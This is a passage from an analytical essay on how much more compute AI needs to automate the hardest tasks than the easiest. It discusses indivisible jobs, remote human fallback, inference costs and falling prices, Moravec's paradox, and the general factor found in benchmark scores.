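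The gap also depends on whether employers can automate part of a job without the rest. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that it could fully automate few of them. Firms usually had to redesign jobs to benefit. A taxi that needs a human driver for 1% of its miles, at unpredictable moments, has to carry the driver for the whole shift.

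For a rough idea of the effect, take the even, lognormal and Pareto curves that each need 4 OOMs to go from 20% to 99% of tasks. Suppose that every job consists of 10 tasks drawn at random, and that AI can take over none of a job's tasks until it can do all 10. If AI can do a share *F* of tasks, it can take over a share *F*^10 of jobs, so it needs to be able to do 85% of tasks to automate 20% of jobs, and 99.9% to automate 99%.

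| OOMs of compute | Even spread | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 99%, separate tasks | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% to 99%, indivisible jobs | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Extra compute to reach 20% | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Extra compute to reach 99% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

If task difficulty is spread evenly, hardly anything is automated for 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute, and then partial and full automation arrive close together. With a lognormal distribution, the gap between partial and full automation shrinks by about a third. With a Pareto tail, the gap widens slightly because some jobs contain a task so hard that it holds up the other nine tasks.

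On these assumptions, the difficulty of partial automation narrows the gap, as Davidson argues, only if the tail is fairly thin. The argument is therefore a weak reply to someone who thinks the tail is very heavy. The example also exaggerates the effect in both directions, because real jobs tend to group tasks of similar difficulty and employers can reorganise at least some jobs.

### Human fallback

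AI may not need to handle edge cases itself, because it can ask a person for help. Waymo's cars do this in ambiguous situations, and a remote assistant might suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week.

It is unclear how often self-driving cars request help from remote assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies the US senator questioned refused to give a figure. Waymo said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that requests per mile had fallen over time and that its software resolved the vast majority before an assistant answered.

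The staffing figures show that people handle little of the driving time, but requests could still be frequent. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took 30 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 assistants could answer one for every three miles the fleet drove. Older figures don't establish how frequent requests are either. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that Waymo reported 21 disengagements of its driving system over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, while an anonymous former remote operator described intervening about 30 times a day.

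Remote help works for problems that can wait. Waymo's assistants advise the car but do not drive it, and they take seconds to answer. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 13 metres every second, so an assistant cannot help when a child runs into the road. Waymo says it does not design these requests for avoiding collisions. The software must still handle every urgent edge case, detect when it needs advice, and find a safe place to stop if the connection fails.

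Human remote assistants also make mistakes. One gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, according to a federal investigation cited by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's advice, but this car did not reject it.

Fallback to remote assistants can widen the measured compute gap. It lets AI take over most of the paid work in a task before AI can do the task alone, so AI reaches the 20% mark with less compute. It does not lower the compute needed for full automation, which requires automating the assistants' work too. The wider gap matters less, though, if the work left at the end needs only one person for every few dozen who once did the task.

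Whether this arrangement works outside driving depends on how quickly a person can understand the problem. A remote assistant can see that a road is blocked within seconds. Someone taking over a half-finished software project may need days to work out what the AI has done, and starting again may be quicker.

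## Compute for training a system and compute for running it

The effective FLOP gap counts training compute, which a developer uses once to produce a model that anyone can then copy. It leaves out what a company that automates a job pays for human backup and for inference compute, the compute needed to run the model each time it does a task.

An employer gains from replacing a worker only if running the model costs less than the wage. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) formalises this comparison by giving each AI agent and each person a function *s*(*x*), the score they reach on a task after spending *x*. The inverse of this function gives the spending needed to reach a given score, and AI is cheaper if it needs less than the person does. A model with a very low hourly price can still fail this test if its score levels off below a professional's, because no amount of spending would then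 be enough to match the professional.

### Whether there is enough compute to run the models

Davidson separates AI that can readily perform a task from AI that can readily automate it. Automating the task also takes enough compute to run a copy for every person replaced. In his simulations, Davidson found that this extra condition rarely held anything up, because the chips that trained AGI could go on to run an enormous number of copies:

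copies = training compute ÷ (length of the training run × compute per second for each copy)

He assumes that training AGI takes 10^36 FLOP and that running each copy takes 10^16 FLOP per second. If the training run lasts four months, or about 10^7 seconds, the same chips can run 10^13 copies, which matches his figure of about 10 trillion. Even if every task needed 1,000 times as much reasoning as he assumes, the chips could still run 10 billion copies, more than the number of people alive.

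This abundance comes from his high estimate of the training requirement. If AGI took only 10^30 FLOP to train and each copy still needed 10^16 FLOP per second, the chips could run 10 million copies, far fewer than there are workers in the United States. The real number would probably be higher, since smaller training runs usually produce smaller models that need less compute to run. Still, someone who thinks the hardest tasks need little training compute has more reason to worry about having enough compute for inference.

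Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects the compute for running AI to matter much more. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that AI systems get slower and more expensive when they have to take many actions in a row, handle images and sound as well as text, or keep track of long documents. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he writes, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the kind of online research OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expects that AI able to do all remote work will at first need at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people who do that work now.

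At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10^15, which would make those chips equivalent to 4 million people. He calculates that if chips keep improving at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 FLOP per second in 20 years, roughly ten times the total for all human brains.

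Three comparisons of speed are weak evidence for a trend in cost. Erdil also points out that in early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 or equivalent chip (the H100 was then Nvidia's standard AI chip). That was close to world output per person and had not risen since ChatGPT's release. But he divides revenue by all the chips, including those used for training, and competition can keep the price of AI's work well below its value.

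Redwood Research reports figures that count against his view. On tasks long enough that leading models succeed only half the time, the models cost about 3% of what a person would. This share has not increased as models have taken on longer tasks, though total bills have gone up because the tasks are bigger. The 3% could be too low for work in general if the models succeed mostly on tasks that need little compute, but the true figure would have to be more than 30 times higher before people became cheaper.

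Compute that is inexpensive for one employer might not stay that way if many employers buy it at once. *GATE* assumes that the cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a sudden attempt to automate a large occupation might push prices up. Such a shortage seems more likely to delay automation than to limit it permanently, since Epoch AI also reports that the data centres companies are building could support more AI agents than the US has workers.

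### Replacing training with inference

Developers can improve a model's results without retraining it by using more compute on each task. A language model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and submit the best. A chess program can search more moves ahead. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

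*GATE* represents this with a multiplier:

capability = training compute × ι^(1/*m*)

where ι is the factor by which inference compute increases and *m* is the number of OOMs of inference needed to replace one OOM of training. *GATE* takes *m* to be between 1 and 2. If it is 2, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and run with 100 times the usual inference compute can do what a model trained with 10^31 FLOP can do. The cost of the trade climbs quickly:

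| Training compute saved | Inference per task if *m* = 1 | Inference per task if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 OOMs | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 3 OOMs | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The trade also has a limit. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites a theoretical model in which it stops at about 3 OOMs, and rejects Davidson's view that theory might allow it to continue almost indefinitely. Past experience suggests a similar limit. According to *GATE*, most single techniques can shift 1 or 2 OOMs between training and inference, and combinations rarely shift more than a few. Davidson guesses that longer thinking could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, which brings full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess simulation. Even with a cut of 3 OOMs, a task 8 OOMs beyond the 20% mark would still need at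 least 5 of those OOMs to come from training.

Automating 100% of tasks takes more training compute than automating 20%. Extra inference compute narrows this gap only if it cuts the training requirement by a larger factor for the hardest tasks than for those near the 20% mark. In *GATE*, giving every task 100 times more inference compute cuts each task's training requirement by the same factor, so the ratio between the 20% and 100% requirements doesn't change.

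Wages are one reason to expect this. Suppose a customer-service reply is worth $5 and costs $0.50 to generate, while a research project is worth $500,000 and costs $500. The employer could multiply inference by 10 for the reply and by 1,000 for the project before AI became as expensive as people. If *m* is 1, this lowers the training requirement by 1 OOM for the reply and 3 for the project, so a gap of 4 OOMs between them shrinks to 2. If *m* is 2, the gap shrinks to 3. Inference can thus narrow the training gap, but in both cases the project now costs $500,000 to run, so the employer saves nothing by automating it.

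Whether extra training is worth its cost also depends on how often people need the task done. An extra $1 billion of training that cuts the cost of a job from $1,000 to $10 pays for itself after about a million jobs. Common tasks easily exceed that number, but a rare task may never reach it unless the same training also improves other work. A mathematical conjecture, for example, needs proving only once. Developers therefore have good reason to use a lot of inference compute on rare, valuable problems. But making many attempts helps most when a computer can check the answers. When only an expert can judge the work, extra attempts may just give the expert more to read.

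### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of AI has fallen or risen over the same period, depending on what is held fixed. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They recovered old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) each model used. They then estimated how the price of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

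| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software benchmark is the closest of the three to paid work, but its estimate is the least certain, with an interval that includes no fall in price at all. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year and the price of reaching the lowest only 1.7-fold, so the newest abilities were getting cheaper fastest.

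Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen while prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best available performance costs ten times as much. For the science questions, they found that about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle in 2024 to run its o3 model in a high-compute setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A score obtained that way is evidence that the model can do the task, but poor evidence that anyone would pay that much to have it done.

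Other methods give much slower price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed for models of equal capability. This price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or by 29% to 59% under alternative treatments of the capability scale. Half of the fall came in two months, when cheaper or more capable models entered the market. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

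The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, and a new model may cost less per token but use many more of them. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The three estimates of the annual change in the logarithm of the price were −0.48, 0.31 and 0.79, all with intervals that included zero. The main problem was that the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

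Those results don't refute the faster declines. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas an employer needs only the cheapest one that can do the job. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold each year since 2023, and notes that the per-task data include too few of the relevant models to test it. The cheapest-model figures are the right ones for judging when a task becomes affordable, but they are probably optimistic, because developers can tune a cheap model to do well on a benchmark more easily than they can make it reliable in a job.

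### Ord and Epoch AI on the burden of inference

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs will hold back AI progress for a long time. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise on problems and strengthening whatever led to success. Ord thinks this helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, most of the benefit comes with a higher running cost on every task, and unlike a training cost, that cost does not shrink per user as more people use the model.

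Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor use of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes his evidence, then disputes it. The evidence comes from two graphs that OpenAI published with its o1 reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics test, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In the notation of *GATE*, *m* would be 0.5, so inference would be a much better use of compute than Epoch's model assumes.

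Epoch AI agrees that inference is often the more efficient way to improve performance, and that newly possible tasks can be expensive. But the comparison relies on slopes read from a few points on graphs whose compute axes have no numbers. In a smaller experiment, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, so o1's curve may be a poor guide to later systems.

Epoch's main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls too quickly for the burden to last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of the questions on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the token count did, by about a factor of 3 in eight months, or about 5 a year. Epoch puts the general trend at very roughly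 5 to 10 times a year, but warns that it could slow. Small models trained to imitate larger ones are often brittle, and below some size a model may be unable to work as a general agent.

Epoch has the stronger argument for tasks that AI can already do, since falling prices can make an unaffordable system cheap within a few years. Ord's point applies to the next task to be automated, which may start at a higher price than the last one did. If starting prices keep rising relative to wages, each harder task will take longer to become affordable. Redwood Research's steady 3% suggests that this has not been happening, but nobody knows the starting prices for the hardest tasks.

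### How long a task takes to pay

The wait depends on how far the starting cost exceeds the wage and how fast the cost falls:

years until AI is cheaper = log(starting cost ÷ wage cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

A 40-hour job costs $2,400 if a professional does it at $60 an hour. Epoch imagines a first AI system that can build the web interface for a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If AI's price for the 40-hour job also started at $50,000, it would cost about 21 times as much as the professional. If that price fell tenfold each year, AI would be cheaper than the professional after 1.3 years. If it fell 40% a year, the rate Zhu found for tokens, this would take about 6 years, assuming that the number of tokens per job stayed the same.

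| Starting cost of a $2,400 job | Tenfold fall each year | 40% fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.3 years | 1.4 years |
| $50,000 | 1.3 years | 6 years |
| $5 million | 3.3 years | 15 years |

A starting cost of 2,000 times the wage delays automation by just over three years at the faster rate and by 15 years at the slower rate. How fast the cost falls can therefore affect the date of automation as much as several orders of magnitude of training compute.

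The formula also shows when it makes sense to replace training with inference. Suppose a model that could do the job for $2,400 needs 1 OOM more training compute than today's, and that *m* is 2. Today's model could do the job with 100 times the inference, for $240,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, that would drop to $2,400 in two years. But if effective training compute also grows tenfold a year, as Korinek estimated, the model with more training would arrive in one. The extra inference would allow an earlier demonstration but not earlier automation. It would bring automation forward only if the job were cheap enough to stay affordable with 100 times the inference.

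So far the example assumes that the model succeeds every time. If each attempt costs *c* to run and *v* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a good result is

(*c* + *v*) ÷ *p*

provided that attempts are independent and the checker always recognises a good result. Suppose the model succeeds half the time and a professional needs 20 hours to check each attempt. Checking costs $1,200 an attempt and takes two attempts on average, which adds up to the full $2,400 before the employer has paid for any compute. Even free inference would not make the job worth automating until the model failed less often or someone found a quicker way to check its work.

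## Moravec's paradox as a guide to which tasks need most compute

Moravec compared AI progress to a rising flood, in which the tasks on the highest ground are automated last. The comparison doesn't show which tasks those are, and how hard people find a task is often a poor guide. Moravec offered an explanation for this mismatch, and if he is right, forecasters could use it to identify the most demanding tasks before AI can do them.

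### Reasoning, perception and movement

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the experience behind it. By the early 1970s, reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

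*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Moravec's evolutionary explanation of the paradox. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Everyone has these skills, so people rarely find them impressive. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, which makes it seem harder than it is.

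Moravec also tried to measure the difference. A retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. In 1991 he judged that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. This spread of 12 orders of magnitude is wider than Davidson's whole range for the compute gap, although Moravec was comparing the power needed to run a skill, not to train it.

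Chess took more compute than the paradox suggests. Moravec noted that chess machines reached world-champion level with about 1/30 of the processing power he attributed to a human brain, so playing one closed game at the highest level took only about 1.5 orders of magnitude less than his estimate for everything a brain does.

### Erdil's genome argument

How long ago a skill evolved is not enough to tell us whether it is hard for computers. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers a fuller explanation that starts from how much information evolution can pass on.

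The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400). The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to list the strength of every connection, the brain's equivalent of an AI model's parameters. It has room for an architecture, a learning algorithm and some basic instincts. On this view, evolution produced the brain's design and its way of learning, and each person's brain then trains itself during their life.

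The cost of that training follows from the brain's speed. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds before turning 30:

(10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second) × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

The largest AI training runs already use more compute than this, and far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Erdil concludes that if people still do a task better than AI, the brain must have a better algorithm for it.

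He expects the brain's advantage to be greatest where a skill is old and improving it has long helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it helps an animal little if the rest of its species is bad at it. Research mathematics is too new. The argument also depends on evolution having kept producing better designs, since extra time would make no difference if the best one had appeared early.

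Erdil identifies skills that evolution has optimised heavily by how little people differ in them. Natural selection leaves little variation in something it has optimised heavily, so nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than everyone else's, while a mathematician might be ten times as productive as a colleague. People treat such differences as a sign of difficulty, which is why chess looks harder than walking. Erdil's rule is that the further the best people are ahead of the median person after equal training, the earlier AI should be able to do the task. He presents this as one signal among many. It is hard to apply because few studies compare people with the same amount of training. A concert violinist, for example, is far better than an amateur but has also practised far more.

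Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, also disputes the step from a small genome to learning within a lifetime. He agrees that the genome cannot hold a full wiring diagram, but argues that it stores a compressed one, which produces most animal behaviour. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of spiders, which can build webs soon after birth. If human sight and movement depend on inherited circuits, an estimate of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP may leave out much of what it took to produce them. This is probably less of a problem for people than for spiders. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of each of its neurons, whereas people have 100 billion neurons and only a few billion bits of genome. But the evolutionarily old skills central to Erdil's argument are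 also the most likely to be partly inherited.

### The predicted order and events up to late 2026

Erdil expected AI to partly or fully automate four kinds of work relatively early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that requires no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He thought AI would make managers more productive and that they would keep their positions. He expected AI to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later because that work requires dexterity.

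Mathematics fits this prediction best. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, write that recent breakthroughs on long-standing open problems put the latest AI systems at the level of highly skilled researchers. Software also fits. By 2025, models were repairing enough software for Gundlach and colleagues to track the cost of the repairs. Plumbing and car repair were still human work in late 2026. AI has achieved less in management. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, describes mediocre but promising results when the AI company Anthropic had a model run an online shop.

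But this prediction was not difficult, because by December 2024 language models already wrote code and image generators made pictures. Someone who just extrapolated from existing products would have predicted a similar order.

Driving is harder to explain with Moravec's paradox. It depends on sight and quick reactions, and most adults can learn it, yet Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in Phoenix four years before Erdil wrote. He could answer that drivers make only simple movements, or that driving is little more than a century old. But if a job can be classed as old because it relies on sight or as new because it involves steering, a forecaster cannot tell in advance which group it belongs to.

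Schaal extended Erdil's criteria to more than 19,000 tasks in the O\*NET database. Three language models scored each task on how much people's performance varies, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, how much data exists, and whether the brain has an algorithmic advantage. Management, technical and scientific occupations scored as the most exposed to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. This agrees with Erdil, but it is not independent evidence because the models applied his theory. The scores can also be wrong. Pharmacy technicians were among the five most exposed occupations, apparently because the weakest of the three models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title.

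### From better algorithms to more compute

Even if Erdil is right about the order in which tasks will be automated, the last tasks may not need the most compute. His argument shows, at most, that the brain has better algorithms for perception and movement. That raises the compute needed only if developers can make up for a worse algorithm by scaling it up.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) lists four things that together should be enough to build a network for any cognitive task a brain can do: as much compute as a brain uses to run, as much as it uses to learn, as much data as a person encounters while growing up, and an algorithm as good as the brain's. He writes that for most tasks, developers lack only the algorithm. He thinks the first human-level systems will use worse algorithms and make up for it with more compute for training and inference, but he does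 not estimate how much more.

Suppose AI needs 10 times as much compute as a brain to learn to draft contracts, and 10 million times as much to learn the perception and control that plumbing requires. If a brain needs 10^24 FLOP to learn either, AI needs 10^25 for contracts and 10^31 for plumbing, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). A new method that cut the multiple for plumbing from 10 million to 100 would shrink the gap to 1 OOM. Davidson's effective compute cannot represent this change as ordinary software progress, because it applies a single multiplier to every task. If performance at plumbing levels off too low however large the training run, automating it will require a new algorithm.

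In the 1970s, Moravec and his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed about whether AI needed more computing power. McCarthy thought existing computers could support human-level intelligence and that the field was short of ideas. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He conceded that Moravec's millionfold increase might still be part of the shortest path. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls expecting faster computers to provide a platform for evolving the algorithms. His essay *Ripples and Puddles* says the assumption that existing hardware is sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is preposterous for sensing.

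The history of computer vision partly supports both of them. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but that vision improved dramatically only around 2012, once they implemented them on graphics processors. So Moravec was right that vision lacked compute. But the added compute helped because a suitable algorithm was available. Moravec had listed neural networks, the basis of deep learning, among the fads of the 1980s, and there is little reason to think that the vision programs he preferred would have done as well on the same hardware.

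Searching for a better algorithm could also take a lot of compute. Erdil puts an upper limit of 10^45 FLOP on the search, based on how much useful computation physics would have allowed during evolution. He estimates that developers have used 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP so far, and assumes the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude (OOM) between that and the limit. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 OOMs. He takes this as about a 20% chance of success, then halves it to allow for errors in the model. Such a search could delay automation of the last tasks for decades without making the final training run any larger.

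### Separate compute costs for physical work

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* assumes a fixed difference in how much compute cognitive and physical work need. It modifies the growth model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where labour's share of income falls to zero as AI takes over all essential work. In the modified version, labour keeps a constant share if an essential physical task needs infinite compute.

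In a numerical example of the modified model, replacing an hour of human cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. The world's compute starts at 10^22 FLOP a year and grows by about 22% annually, while people supply a billion hours of labour a year. AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Between those two points, labour receives about half of all income.

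These figures are unreliable. The example rests on estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP per second for a language model's reasoning and 10^15 to 10^18 for a robot's movement and perception. If both are rates per second, they differ by 2 to 7 orders of magnitude, and the example uses 7. The robot estimate is credited to Erdil's 2024 article, which contains no such number. Erdil estimates that the whole brain, which handles both kinds of work, runs on 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

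The 92-year wait comes from an error in units. The estimate of world capacity is 10^22 FLOP per second, but the example treats it as 10^22 FLOP per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the annual figure should be about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If only that error is corrected, AI can do all the cognitive work immediately and all the physical work after about 6 years. This is still not a realistic forecast, because a billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees. The example shows how a difference in the compute needed to run AI on cognitive and physical tasks could prolong human work, but it gives no usable estimate of that difference and doesn't estimate the gap in training compute.

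### Whether the usual examples are a fair sample

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. The usual examples are either easy for people and hard for AI, like playing soccer, or hard for people and easy for AI, like searching the web. But many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers pay little attention to these two groups, and leaving them out creates a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI. An online post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, argues similarly that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

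Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs Moravec praised solved problems such as stacking blocks in small worlds with fully specified rules, and similar programs failed outside them. Reasoning about law or medicine requires common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the hard skills. It also lacks the quick, reliable feedback a chess program gets from winning or losing. Vision was a standard example of a skill that would stay hard for AI, but people stopped citing it after 2012. Narayanan warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly.

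The best reply is that Erdil claims only that difficulty for people is a weak guide to difficulty for AI, which does not require a negative correlation between the two. He bases his predictions on a skill's history, how much people vary at it and how much data exists. The compute gap also covers a narrower set of tasks than Narayanan's, because it includes only paid work that competent professionals can already do. This excludes tasks such as reading undeciphered scripts. The long-tail argument depends on whether perception and movement need far more compute than the other work in that narrower set.

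Looking only at paid work creates another bias. When a task is easy for both people and machines, employers stop paying people to do it once machines are cheap enough. So the easy tasks people are still paid to do are mostly ones machines haven't been able to do. A survey of today's jobs would show something like Moravec's paradox even if the brain had no special advantage in movement.

In a small study, Wang and colleagues gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how many reasoning tokens the models used when they answered correctly. Among puzzles of the same kind, those that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the relationship reversed, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for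 people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

A commenter on the online post had suggested such a pattern, in which people and machines agree on which problems within one kind are harder but differ greatly on how hard each kind is. If paid work is similar, the paradox may help a forecaster compare plumbing with accountancy, but within plumbing, the repairs that plumbers find hardest would probably be hardest for machines too. Five kinds of puzzle are too few to settle this, since replacing one or two could change the overall correlation. The puzzles were also simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably, and reasoning tokens measure inference compute, not training compute.

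A fairer test would draw tasks at random, weighted by wages, from a list of paid work made before computers were common, so that it includes work machines have since taken over. Raters who did not know how well AI did each task would judge how old the skill was and how much it had mattered for survival, and researchers would measure how much people with equal training differed in performance. For AI, they would record the effective training compute at which a system first matched a competent professional, since a late date could reflect a lack of data or interest. Tasks that AI still cannot do would stay in the sample, because they may be the ones that need the most compute, and the compute used in the largest failed attempt would serve as a lower bound.

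Researchers could test whether compute can replace a better algorithm by training models of several sizes on the same data for each kind of task, then repeating the experiment with more data or a different method. If the failure rate on physical tasks kept falling with compute, but more slowly than on office tasks, the brain's advantage would create a wide gap between the compute needed to automate each. If the failure rate levelled off until the data or method changed, physical work might still be among the last to be automated, but larger training runs alone would not speed that up.

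## Whether general capability raises performance on easy and hard tasks together

AI models that do well at one kind of work usually do well at others, and this is the best reason to expect only a small gap between the compute needed to automate easy tasks and the compute needed for hard ones. If one underlying ability determines how well a model writes code, answers science questions and handles customer complaints, developers can improve that ability instead of automating the economy task by task, and models may be able to do the hard tasks soon after the easy ones.

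Skills that transfer from one task to another would explain the pattern. Language models first learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, researchers found in 2019 that scaling up this training also seemed to improve models' ability to summarise, draw inferences and judge the sentiment of a passage.

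### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Factor analysis measures how much scores on different tests rise together. It takes a table of models' scores on each test and looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. Psychologists developed it for human intelligence tests, where the first factor, called *g*, typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

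The share is higher for AI models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how long it reasons. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or jobs that involve many steps and tools. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

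Other analyses have used different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models of the recent analyses. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also quotes a 2024 result by Ilić and Gignac, covers the fewest.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
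| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Zhu also tested whether the benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something separate, but they formed no factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its score on a paid-work benchmark, and using three factors raised this only to 81%.

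Models that do well on one test don't always do well on another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models. The number of factors found in benchmark scores also depends on the rule for counting them. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a more permissive rule and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

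A bigger problem is that something other than transfer can produce a strong first factor. Kearns argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the factor's variation. Newer models may be better at everything because skills transfer, or because developers add training data for every skill that people test. Only transfer would help with a task that nobody has trained for. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that fall includes no change, so we can't tell from these data how much of the factor is due to transfer.

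### Hard tests that fell quickly

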